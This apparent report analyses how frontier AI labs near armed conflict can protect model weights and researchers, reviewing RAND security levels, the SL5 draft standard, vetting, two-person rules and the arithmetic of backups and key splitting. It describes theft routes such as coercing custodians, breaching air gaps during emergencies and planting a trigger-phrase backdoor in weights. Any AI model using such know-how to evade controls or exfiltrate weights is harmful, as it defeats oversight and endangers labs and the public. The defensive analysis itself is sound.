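# Securing AI Model Weights and Research Staff Near Armed Conflict

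## What labs must protect, and how a nearby conflict changes the task

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. Even in peacetime, a frontier lab (a company or institute that develops AI models at or near the most capable level of the day) guards its weights against theft and tries to keep the people who know how to make the next set. A nearby war adds the dangers of missiles, military call-ups, threats against employees and governments with emergency powers, which ordinary computer security mostly doesn't address. No lab has published a full record of protecting its weights and staff under those conditions. The evidence comes from security frameworks, chipmakers and defence firms that worked through wars, strike damage, court cases and statutes, and much of it applies only partly to AI labs.

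### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

A language model turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with its weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to predict the next token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. It then repeats the process for the following token. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of example text until the predictions become good. The program that does the multiplying is short and fairly standard, so a strong model differs from a useless one almost entirely in its weights.

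Model weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage space. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the computation needed to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it to process or produce T tokens takes about 2NT, so the two are equal when T = 3D. If the lab trained its trillion-weight model on ten trillion tokens, a thief could generate thirty trillion tokens before using as much computation as the lab used on that single run. A thousand-word answer would take roughly one part in 23 billion of the training computation.

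The rule leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data, so it understates what the lab paid. It also slightly understates the thief's costs. Two terabytes of weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run them, so one working copy needs a dozen or more high-end AI chips. Running a model well has also become more expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains on hard reasoning tasks from letting models use more computing power before they give a final answer, and a thief who wants those gains has to pay for that computation too. The total is still tiny compared with the cost of training, and the lab cannot switch the stolen copy off, watch what the thief does with it, or stop the thief from training its safeguards away.

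### Know-how is a separate asset

A stolen copy stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while the lab keeps building better models. Keeping up with the lab requires knowing which data to use, which plausible methods fail at scale, and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for specific tasks. Some of this knowledge is in code and notes, but the rest is in researchers' heads, where it can't be encrypted or backed up.

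Buyers pay for know-how as well as software. In November 2026 Amazon agreed to buy the optimisation software of Decart, a Tel Aviv startup, and to take on its founders, researchers and engineers. *Amazon buys Decart's AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source for the price and for the detail that Amazon is not buying Decart's AI models. Decart has about 100 employees, so the price works out at about $75 million per employee, although it also covers the software. The payment terms are better evidence of what Amazon values. According to *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), in the Israeli business daily Globes, the founders must stay five years to collect the full amount, and most of the money arrives in the later years. Amazon would have little reason to insist on this if only the code were valuable.

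Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a different example of the same point. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI had no product in July 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia still invested $5 billion and gained access to SSI's "closely guarded research" (Evertiq, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its 'closely guarded research'*).

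### Three aims and five pressures

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping the weights secret, and it fails when an engineer copies the file to a drive and walks out with it. The research organisation RAND grades protection against theft on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Integrity means keeping the weights unaltered, and it fails when someone retrains them slightly so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a particular phrase. Availability means keeping the weights usable, and it fails when a fire destroys the only copy, or when the one person who can unlock the backup is out of reach.

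Labs that publish their weights have deliberately given up the first aim, but they still need the other two. A future design could make availability harder to maintain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relays speculation that SSI has found a way to update a model's weights while the model reads a document. If so, a backup from last week would differ slightly from the model in use today.

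All of this applies to a lab anywhere. A jurisdiction is conflict-exposed if attackers can reach a lab's sites, the military can call up the lab's staff, or a government at war or close to it can compel the lab. Together, these conditions create five pressures.

Strikes endanger availability first. A missile can destroy the machines in a data centre, and a hit on a substation or cable can stop them without damaging the building. Confidentiality can be lost the same night, because some drives will survive the blast and soldiers, rescue crews and looters may enter a site that no longer has doors or guards.

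A call-up, an order to report for military service as a conscript or reservist, can remove an employee for months at very short notice. Suppose a lab has three custodians, people cleared to handle the weights or the keys that unlock them, and requires two of them for any sensitive step. If the army calls up two, the third cannot carry out those steps alone, and the lab loses availability. If a manager waives the two-person rule to restore it, the lab weakens the confidentiality and integrity of its weights during a war.

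Attackers who threaten staff may be after the weights or the staff themselves. An attacker who gets a password by threatening an engineer or the engineer's parents breaches confidentiality, and also integrity if the attacker forces a change to the model. An attacker who kills or abducts a researcher deprives the lab of know-how. Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe data, so they fit this second case badly, though availability is the closest because the lab may no longer be able to repair or continue its work.

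An insider is someone with authorised access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. Loss of confidentiality is the most likely harm, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed for months, but an insider can also use the same access to tamper with or delete files. War can add motives, such as a belief that the theft serves a country or concern for relatives in territory the other side controls. A lab that hires quickly to replace called-up staff may also vet new hires less carefully.

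A government can endanger all three aims, often lawfully, by demanding a copy of the weights, ordering a change in what the model will do, or requisitioning the data centre. The general term is compelled access, which means access to data, keys, premises or people that a state obtains by law or force. Security measures that keep intruders out do little when a state orders someone with authorised access to comply.

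### What each kind of site holds

News reports say that an AI company "has opened in" a country, and the phrase covers four quite different things.

| Site | What it normally holds | What an attacker gains by seizing it | What the lab loses if a strike destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | Contracts, customer details, laptops with ordinary accounts | Customer data and a starting point for hacking | Local business |
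| Research office | Researchers, code, experimental results, accounts that reach weights elsewhere | Know-how, and perhaps a route to the weights | People and their knowledge; the main weights survive |
| Data centre that serves a model | Complete working copies of the models on offer, users' requests | Those models | Service in the region; other copies survive |
| Data centre that trains a model | Unreleased weights, saved versions, training code and data | The next model and much of the recipe | Up to months of training, if no recent copy exists elsewhere |

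People easily underrate the third row. A lab has to load the weights into the chips at any site that answers users. A company that opens a data centre to give nearby customers faster answers has therefore placed a full copy of its model in that country, unless the site only passes requests on to machines abroad. Versions saved during training include extra numbers that let training resume after an interruption, which can make each version several times the size of the finished weights. Sending regular copies abroad from a training site therefore takes more time and capacity.

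The categories overlap. A research office may keep small experimental models on its own machines, and a salesperson's laptop may have more access than anyone intended.

### Who is exposed today

The clearest cases are in Israel, where Iranian missiles struck the Tel Aviv area in June 2025 and the army has repeatedly called up reservists from technology firms since October 2023.

SSI, which does research in Tel Aviv, had hired more than 50 people for its offices there and in Palo Alto by August 2026, according to Globes. In March 2025 an industry executive quoted in Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* described a flat company without team leaders, whose staff share a single project and see "no real separation" between the two offices. If staff in both offices also share access to the model weights, a threat to someone in Tel Aviv could expose weights stored in another country.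 The press has not reported where SSI stores its weights. In April 2025 Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* reported that Alphabet's cloud division had agreed to offer SSI access to its AI chips, so at least some of the training may take place in data centres that SSI does not own.

SSI hides its staff instead of fortifying a campus. Globes found that employees do not name the company on social media and that many work from home to keep their work confidential. This makes staff harder to identify and spreads them across many addresses, which helps protect them against strikes as well as recruiters and spies. But it also moves sensitive work into unguarded flats, and this kind of secrecy is hard to maintain. Globes had already published several of the researchers' names.

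A second Israeli company, the entrepreneur Amnon Shashua's doubleAI, calls itself a "frontier lab" and employs about 30 research and development staff in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The company is exposed to the nearby conflict whether or not its models reach the frontier.

Decart nearly became a research site for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic negotiated to buy the company for roughly $6 billion and effectively finished examining it, but withdrew in early September 2026 for reasons that were never publicly established, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026). Some coverage that month treated the purchase as almost complete. According to sources close to Decart cited in Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition*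 (2026), Anthropic wanted the roughly 100 employees to move to California, and the founders refused. The same article relays Bloomberg's suggestions that Anthropic may have been unimpressed by the technology or thought it could build its own. These are commercial explanations, and it would be a stretch to read a judgement about missile risk into them. Still, if Decart's side is right, the deal would have moved the know-how out of a conflict-exposed jurisdiction, but the people who held it were unwilling to leave.

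Anthropic did not acquire a research team in Israel, and it had no development centre there in July 2026, according to Globes' *OpenAI to manage Israel operations from abroad* (2026). If regulators approve, Amazon will acquire the Decart team instead, through its chip arm, Annapurna Labs. Annapurna was an Israeli startup, so the team may well stay in Tel Aviv, though reports of the signing do not confirm this.

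OpenAI, by contrast, initially kept its distance. In July, sources close to the company told Globes that it planned neither an Israeli office nor a manager for Israel alone, and would work through representatives in Europe. Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had softened this position and hired two executives in Israel to promote its products, reporting to its British arm, while Anthropic had signed up three local partner firms. Both arrangements are sales operations, and neither requires weights in the country. An attacker who raided them would find customer lists, and the two executives could face threats like anyone else.

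Exposure to conflict takes other forms outside Israel. Anthropic has an office in Seoul, about 50 kilometres from North Korea, although the vast majority of its developers work in San Francisco, according to Globes' *Anthropic expanding Israel marketing and sales* (2026). South Korea, which conscripts young men, also has its own model developers, including Naver and LG AI Research. The Gulf is within range of Iranian missiles and drones. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is building the Stargate UAE data-centre campus there for OpenAI. Taiwan and Ukraine are less known for frontier labs, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Ukraine has maintained a large technology workforce through years of war.

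For any of these places, the two main kinds of protection, against theft and against bombs, favour opposite arrangements. Keeping few copies of the weights in few places reduces the risk of theft, because each extra copy gives a thief another building to enter and another group of people to bribe or threaten. But a missile can destroy any one building however good its locks are, so the weights are more likely to survive bombing if there are several copies, far apart.

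## What weight-security frameworks require, and what they assume about location

The best-known guidance on protecting weights favours few copies in few places, because it is meant to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the top of that scale and goes further, confining each working set of weights to a single building. A lab near a war can use both documents, but it has to check whether each control would still work if the power were out, some of the team were serving in the military, or enemy troops were outside the building.

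### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government officials who specialise in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two insider-threat specialists.

With experts' help, the researchers divided attackers into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights. The list runs from unpatched software to military takeover. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

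The experts then rated each vector's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score roughly estimates how likely one operation would be to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. Success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them. The score depends on whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to, given the cost and the risk. Willingness matters a great deal near a war because hostilities can change it suddenly.

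Any score above 1 calls for a defence. If a vector scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, but 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, defences against it start at SL4, and the SL3 list includes none. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. The researchers used the scoring rule as a starting point and adjusted the levels after several rounds of discussion.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough means | Main additions to the level below |
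|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular updates, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; managed keys; guarded data centres; tracking of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider | Central storage on dedicated machines; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; several people to approve sensitive acts; two independent security layers |
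| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, one year, $10 million, state resources | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing; integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; no key recovery; personal protection for executives and custodians; eight layers |

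Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, even from whoever runs the machine. In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

Some of the SL5 measures could harm a lab during a war. One bars any alternative way of recovering the keys, so if a strike kills the people who hold them, the weights stay secret but nobody can use them again. Another puts security ahead of availability, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. This restriction is reasonable when the fault is a software bug and the repair can wait, but it is much more harmful when a blast has damaged the cooling and the machines are overheating.

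### The attacks that war makes likelier

RAND describes an armed break-in as one by better-trained people who are ready to drug or attack the guards. Its example is an ordinary robbery in which attackers entered a Chicago data facility, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth such break-in there in two years. States have more to lose than robbers do, because if the police catch their agents, the agents' training and equipment would point to the state that sent them. During a war, fewer police are available to catch them, and armed strangers attract less attention.

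Only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations can mount a military takeover of a data centre. RAND notes that it would not be too difficult for them, since they train people to attack much harder targets. Its examples are the Myanmar coup, when soldiers entered data centres, and the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Armies are normally deterred from attacking a data centre by the enormous resources it would take and the retaliation that would follow. Two countries that are already bombing each other have already committed most of those resources and are already facing most of that retaliation.

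War can make the feasibility scores wrong because it changes what an attacker is willing to do, even though the building, its locks and the attacker's skills may stay the same. An attack vector that deserved a 1 in peacetime, and so required no defence at a given level, might deserve a 3 a week later. A lab near a conflict should therefore redo the scoring for its own site instead of relying on the published levels to choose its defences.

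Criminals as well as states can extort lab staff. States can jail people or threaten their relatives, and RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A minor criminal can find out where an engineer lives and threaten them with a knife. Recruiters can also hide who they work for and invent a cause that appeals to the target. In wartime, an enemy agent could pose as an officer of the engineer's own side. Yet personal protection for staff first appears at SL5, the level meant for the most capable attackers in the world. A lab whose employees live within reach of a hostile intelligence service has good reason to protect them before the rest of its security reaches that level.

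In the last two vectors, the organisation itself grants the access. In an organisational leverage attack, someone gains financial or legal power over the lab, perhaps through an investment that looked innocent, and later uses it to force the lab to give access. With organisationally approved access, some or all of the lab's leaders knowingly cooperate, often in secret. War makes both easier. A lab that has lost customers, premises or insurance needs money and favours, and the government or investor who supplies them can ask for access in return. Vetting investors, which starts at SL4, helps against leverage. Encryption and locked doors do very little against either vector, because the people giving access have permission to do so.

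RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights without anyone noticing. RAND warns that labs will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. This warning gets a single bullet point but deserves more. Such a service can send inspectors, detain staff or order the telephone company to help, and the lab has no higher authority to protect it. Occupation can put a lab in the same position without the lab moving, because the foreign attacker becomes the local authority.

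The other limit is that the levels cover only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights. RAND acknowledges that integrity and availability are important but sets them aside. A lab could therefore meet every requirement up to SL5 and still lose its model to a single missile. RAND treats extra copies mainly as a danger. One of its 38 attack vectors is a poorly secured copy, such as a backup, a leftover training file or a researcher's temporary copy. From SL2 upwards, RAND advises labs to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems.

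### What expert judgement can and cannot settle

Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Counting published incidents would therefore understate what states can do, so it makes sense to ask people who have run or investigated such operations.

There were also very few public cases of leaked weights. RAND could point to one clear leak of a leading model and arguably a second. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Both cases involved people or organisations that had received the weights legitimately. They support the emphasis on insiders and stray copies, but they don't show how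 SL4 or SL5 would hold up against a state, let alone an army.

The experts agreed most about familiar digital attacks and weaker attackers. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence (recruiting or coercing people), the areas that a conflict changes most. They also disagreed more about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so a score in the middle may describe a view that few of them held. RAND acknowledges this, and describes its scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than as averages.

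Most of the people RAND interviewed came from information security or AI development. None of the groups consisted of military engineers, civil-defence planners or people who had kept a data centre running under bombardment, although some individuals may have had such experience. The interviewees' judgement is good evidence about which thefts are possible and which defences belong together, but weak evidence about how those defences behave in a war, because RAND didn't ask them about that.

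### The SL5 standard, tested against a site under fire

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, is a preliminary draft focused on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips. Unlike RAND's report, it names confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives, but most of its controls are meant to prevent leaks and tampering.

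The main intended user is a lab close to automating its own research. Such a lab gets more value from running its models internally than from selling access to them, so it can tolerate a degree of isolation that would make a public chatbot unworkable.

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, but traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. If a strike cuts the cable, staff can't fall back on the public internet. The encryption devices fail closed, so a broken one stops traffic instead of letting it through unprotected. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for these devices as an open question, which is urgent near a war because a single damaged device could split the lab's network in two.

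Air-gapped networks sometimes connect to the outside by accident, even in peacetime. One expert told RAND that secret US air-gapped networks made unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. Attackers can also provoke a connection by disrupting an important service and waiting for the organisation, in its rush to restore it, to plug in a device that should have stayed outside. A missile strike creates the same urgency, so an attacker who has prepared malicious software for that moment may not need to cause the disruption.

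The air gap also means that anyone using the SL5 network has to sit in one of its secure rooms and can't work from a flat or a shelter. SSI lets researchers work from home to keep a low profile, but staff on an SL5 network could not do that.

Within the SL5 network, software may access the weights directly only inside a weight enclave, an isolated set of machines in one building. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs there, so engineers can't write and run code interactively. This protects well against sabotage, but it also means that an engineer trying to keep damaged machines running can't improvise a script, and that the lab needs its testers and signers available in an emergency.

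A lab may have several enclaves in different buildings, but no network may connect them directly. The model can survive a strike that destroys one enclave if the lab has already put a copy elsewhere.

Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each lab. If a lab wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take a year, it must cap outbound data at roughly 63 kilobytes per second (two trillion bytes over about 31.5 million seconds). At four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens of plain text a second, enough for some 300 users at 50 tokens a second each. An internal research team could work within this limit, but a popular commercial service could not.

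The physical cap slows the lab's own transfers as much as a thief's. If the front line moves towards the building and management decides to send the weights abroad over the network, the transfer will also take a year. A saved version of an unfinished training run is five times the size, so it would take five years. If staff could lift the cap in an emergency, a kidnapper could force them to lift it.

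The standard's alternative is to carry the data out on encrypted drives. This can be much faster than the network, but somebody has to get into the building, complete the approvals and travel by whatever roads and flights are still open. It makes sense to do this before the war starts and to repeat it regularly. Rate limits were among the measures that RAND's experts debated most heatedly, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. That debate was not about evacuation, which is a separate drawback of rate limits.

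**Shielded rooms.** Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data. Thiergart and colleagues therefore borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on secure rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Inside the enclave, shielded cabinets must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

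These rules are meant to prevent eavesdropping. A windowless room may protect its occupants from flying glass, but the summary of the rules includes no requirement that would make it a bomb shelter, and a cracked wall or bent door can ruin the shielding even if the computers still work. Because wireless devices are banned, nobody inside can receive an air-raid warning by phone, so the lab needs a wired alarm. The doors that stop intruders from following an employee in will also slow evacuation.

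The rules also assume that help is close by. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if sensitive material is in locked containers, and within five minutes if it isn't. Guards may not be able to meet either limit during a missile attack, when they should be taking cover.

The US rules vary with the host country. For secure rooms abroad that are not under an ambassador's authority, the technical specifications behind ICD 705 base construction requirements on a State Department list of threat ratings. These ratings cover technical threats, chiefly bugging and interception, but not bombardment, so regular missile fire on a city would not by itself require stronger walls. Thiergart and colleagues instead select requirements from the directive according to whether the lab wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods. They also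 let the lab's chief security officer certify the rooms, though they question whether that gives the same assurance as government accreditation. An officer under pressure to reopen a damaged site would have an interest in approving the repairs.

Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews candidates and their references. Staff undergo new checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. New staff can receive provisional access, with extra safeguards, while vetting continues.

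This system handles sudden vacancies poorly, because a lab that loses custodians in a week can't properly vet outsiders in the same week. It must either have deputies ready or rely on provisional access during a crisis. Labs outside the United States face a more basic problem, since Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled what counts as equivalent screening for non-US citizens and international offices. They also doubt that private vetting can stop the strongest states, and suggest that labs may need government help. In a jurisdiction exposed to conflict, that government may be one of the parties the lab is worried about.

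The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be in a secure room at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including employees one level below, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a SenL-5 custodian.

The rule helps against extortion, since an attacker can no longer get the weights by threatening one custodian. But it requires many staff, and military call-ups reduce the number available. A strike increases the need for staff at the same time, because electricians, cooling engineers and firefighters all need escorts. The US government text behind the control advises organisations to consider the risk of dual approval when public safety requires an immediate response. The SL5 draft repeats that advice but doesn't add an emergency procedure. A lab near a war should write one in advance,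 and it should distinguish between letting firefighters in and letting one person copy the weights.

### Protecting what researchers know

RAND later extended its scale to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five insight security levels for them, ISL1 to ISL5. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief with the necessary chips and engineers can apply a stolen method to several generations of models.

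The report draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the work on weights, but six are new, including getting information from former employees, glancing at a researcher's screen, and coaxing out secrets in conversation. A brief chat can give away a valuable idea, so a cap on outgoing data offers little protection.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, splitting knowledge up so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2 this means informally telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments, classified documents and spot checks on employees. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, and staff must report certain relationships and may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel, provides living quarters on site, and bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the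 most sensitive compartments.

Like the earlier report, this one is about confidentiality, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider availability only where the two overlap. Near a war, this limited attention to availability may be an even more serious problem for know-how than for weights. A training method is easier to keep secret if only three people understand it, but if one is called up for military service and another is in a car accident, only one person is left who can explain it. On-site housing protects researchers from recruiters, but it also means a single missile could hit all of them. Travel restrictions meant to keep knowledge from leaving the country can delay an evacuation.

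One ISL4 measure, mandatory holidays and rotation of duties, helps with both problems. It is meant to expose insiders, because irregularities tend to surface when someone else takes over the work. It also forces a lab to find out, during normal operations, whether anyone else can do the job.

The evidence behind these levels is again expert opinion. Experts answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts said yes, not that the attack usually works. The scheme for sorting the experts' remarks also defined military takeover in advance as a low-probability scenario. That assumption is reasonable for an office in San Francisco, where the workshop took place, but a lab in Kharkiv or Taipei would want to start from a different one.

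Experts' views also varied with their professional background. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to whether the protection justifies its cost in a particular organisation. Location is part of that calculation, and may decide it for a lab near a hostile intelligence service.

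### What labs and the EU have promised

Labs' published commitments are weaker than the frameworks. Several labs have adopted policies that tie security measures to how dangerous a model is, often by naming the attackers those measures should withstand. In 2024, RAND found that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to stop most attackers but explicitly excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

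The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is less explicit. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define which attackers their measures should stop, and these must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". Only the last phrase covers hostile governments, so each developer has to decide whether it expects one to attack. A company with all its weights in Oregon might argue that it doesn't, but that argument would be much harder to make for a data centre within range of Iranian missiles.

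## How many copies to keep, and who should hold the keys

Nobody has published the odds that a missile will destroy a particular data centre or that a spy will copy the weights from it. Invented odds are still useful for deciding how many copies to keep, because some results hold across a wide range of odds.

Suppose a lab keeps a usable copy of its model at each of n sites. Each year, every site has a 20% chance of being destroyed (d = 0.2) and a 2% chance of having its copy stolen (t = 0.02). If the risks at each site are independent, the chance of losing every copy in a year is dⁿ. A thief has to succeed only once, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. With one site, the risk of loss is 20% and the risk of theft is 2%. With two, both are about 4%. With three, the risk of loss falls to 0.8%, but the risk of theft rises to 5.9%.

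The right number of copies depends on how much worse a theft would be than a loss. A second site cuts the chance of loss by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about two, so it is worth having unless theft is more than eight times as bad. A third cuts the chance of loss by only 3.2 points and raises the chance of theft by almost two more, so it is worth having only if theft is less than about 1.7 times as bad. A lab that publishes its weights can keep as many copies as it likes. A lab that fears its model could help someone build a biological weapon might rate theft as fifty times worse than loss. On these odds, it should keep one copy and accept a one-in-five chance of losing it each year.

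### Why distance matters more than number

The formula dⁿ greatly underestimates the wartime risk of losing every copy, because one war can hit every site. Even in peacetime, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns customers in *REL10-BP01 Deploy the workload to multiple locations* that redundant parts provide their theoretical benefits only if they fail independently.

AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", with several zones in a region. The zones are up to about 100 km apart, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*, so that a flood, earthquake or power failure shouldn't hit two at once. An AWS executive argued that extra distance brings diminishing returns "after a handful of miles", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*. That is reasonable for tornadoes, but a country whose missiles fly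 1,000 km can hit two zones as easily as one. AWS's list of hazards does not include war. After Iranian strikes in 2026, AWS could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

To include this danger, let c be the yearly chance of a war that destroys every site. The lab then loses everything with probability c + (1 − c)dⁿ. The last column below uses c = 5%, another invented figure.

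| Sites, all in one region | At least one copy stolen | All copies lost, if sites are independent | All copies lost, with a 5% chance of a shared war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 0.16% | 5.2% |

The lab's risk of loss never falls below 5%, however many sites it adds in the region. Suppose instead that it has only two sites and moves the second to a country the war can't reach. Even if that site keeps its own 20% chance of destruction, which is unrealistically high for a country at peace, the risk of losing both is 24% × 20%, or 4.8%. Two copies far apart are therefore safer than any number in the same region. If the foreign site has a more plausible 1% chance of destruction, the risk drops to 0.24%.

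The result depends mostly on c. With three neighbouring sites, halving d lowers the risk of loss only from 5.8% to 5.1%, while doubling c raises it to 10.7%. But c is the hardest number to estimate, because a data centre's record of fires and power cuts is almost no help in estimating it.

Shared causes affect theft differently. If the same stolen password opens all three sites, one theft exposes three copies of the same file, which is no worse than exposing one. The chance of at least one theft then stays close to 2% instead of rising to 5.9%. Assuming the sites' risks are independent therefore understates the danger to nearby copies from bombing and may overstate the danger from theft.

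Convenience is still not a good reason to keep only one copy. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 858 terabytes of files on a storage service that 125,000 officials used. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports the explanation that the service had no backup because it was too large. A two-terabyte model is not too large for a lab to back up.

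### What encryption can separate

An encrypted backup is a copy of the weights that can't be read without a secret key. A thief would need both the backup and the key, so the lab can add backups without adding much risk that the weights will be stolen.

Suppose a lab keeps one working copy and two encrypted backups, each of the three at its own site with the same invented odds as before, and the key has a 1% chance of leaking each year. The chance that a thief steals at least one backup drive is about 4%, and the chance that a thief gets both a drive and the key is about 0.04%. The overall risk that someone steals usable weights is then 2.04%, compared with 5.9% for three unencrypted copies. The chance that attackers destroy all three copies is still 0.8%.

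This assumes that the lab never loses the key. If the only copy of the key is in the same building as the working model, a missile that destroys the building also makes both backups unreadable, and the risk of loss returns to 20%. (A lab can also destroy a key deliberately to make the data unreadable, which is called cryptographic erasure.) A thief can keep a stolen drive for years while waiting to get the key, so the lab has to keep guarding old keys for as long as the old weights are worth stealing.

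Encryption can't do the same for a working copy, because the machine must decrypt the weights before the chips can use them to answer a user. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during computation, which makes the chips' computing cores attractive targets for a physical attack, so they require tamper protection for the chips.

In the theft formula, n should therefore count every site that runs the model, while properly encrypted backups hardly count. A company that serves customers from three cities near a front line has three copies worth stealing, even if it encrypts every disk. It can greatly reduce its exposure by running the model in one place and keeping backups elsewhere, though some customers will get slower answers.

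### Splitting the key

Keeping extra copies of a key guards against loss but makes theft easier. Encrypting the key only creates another key to protect. Security engineers still use the solution from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which divides the key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

Shamir started with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that only the other six can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

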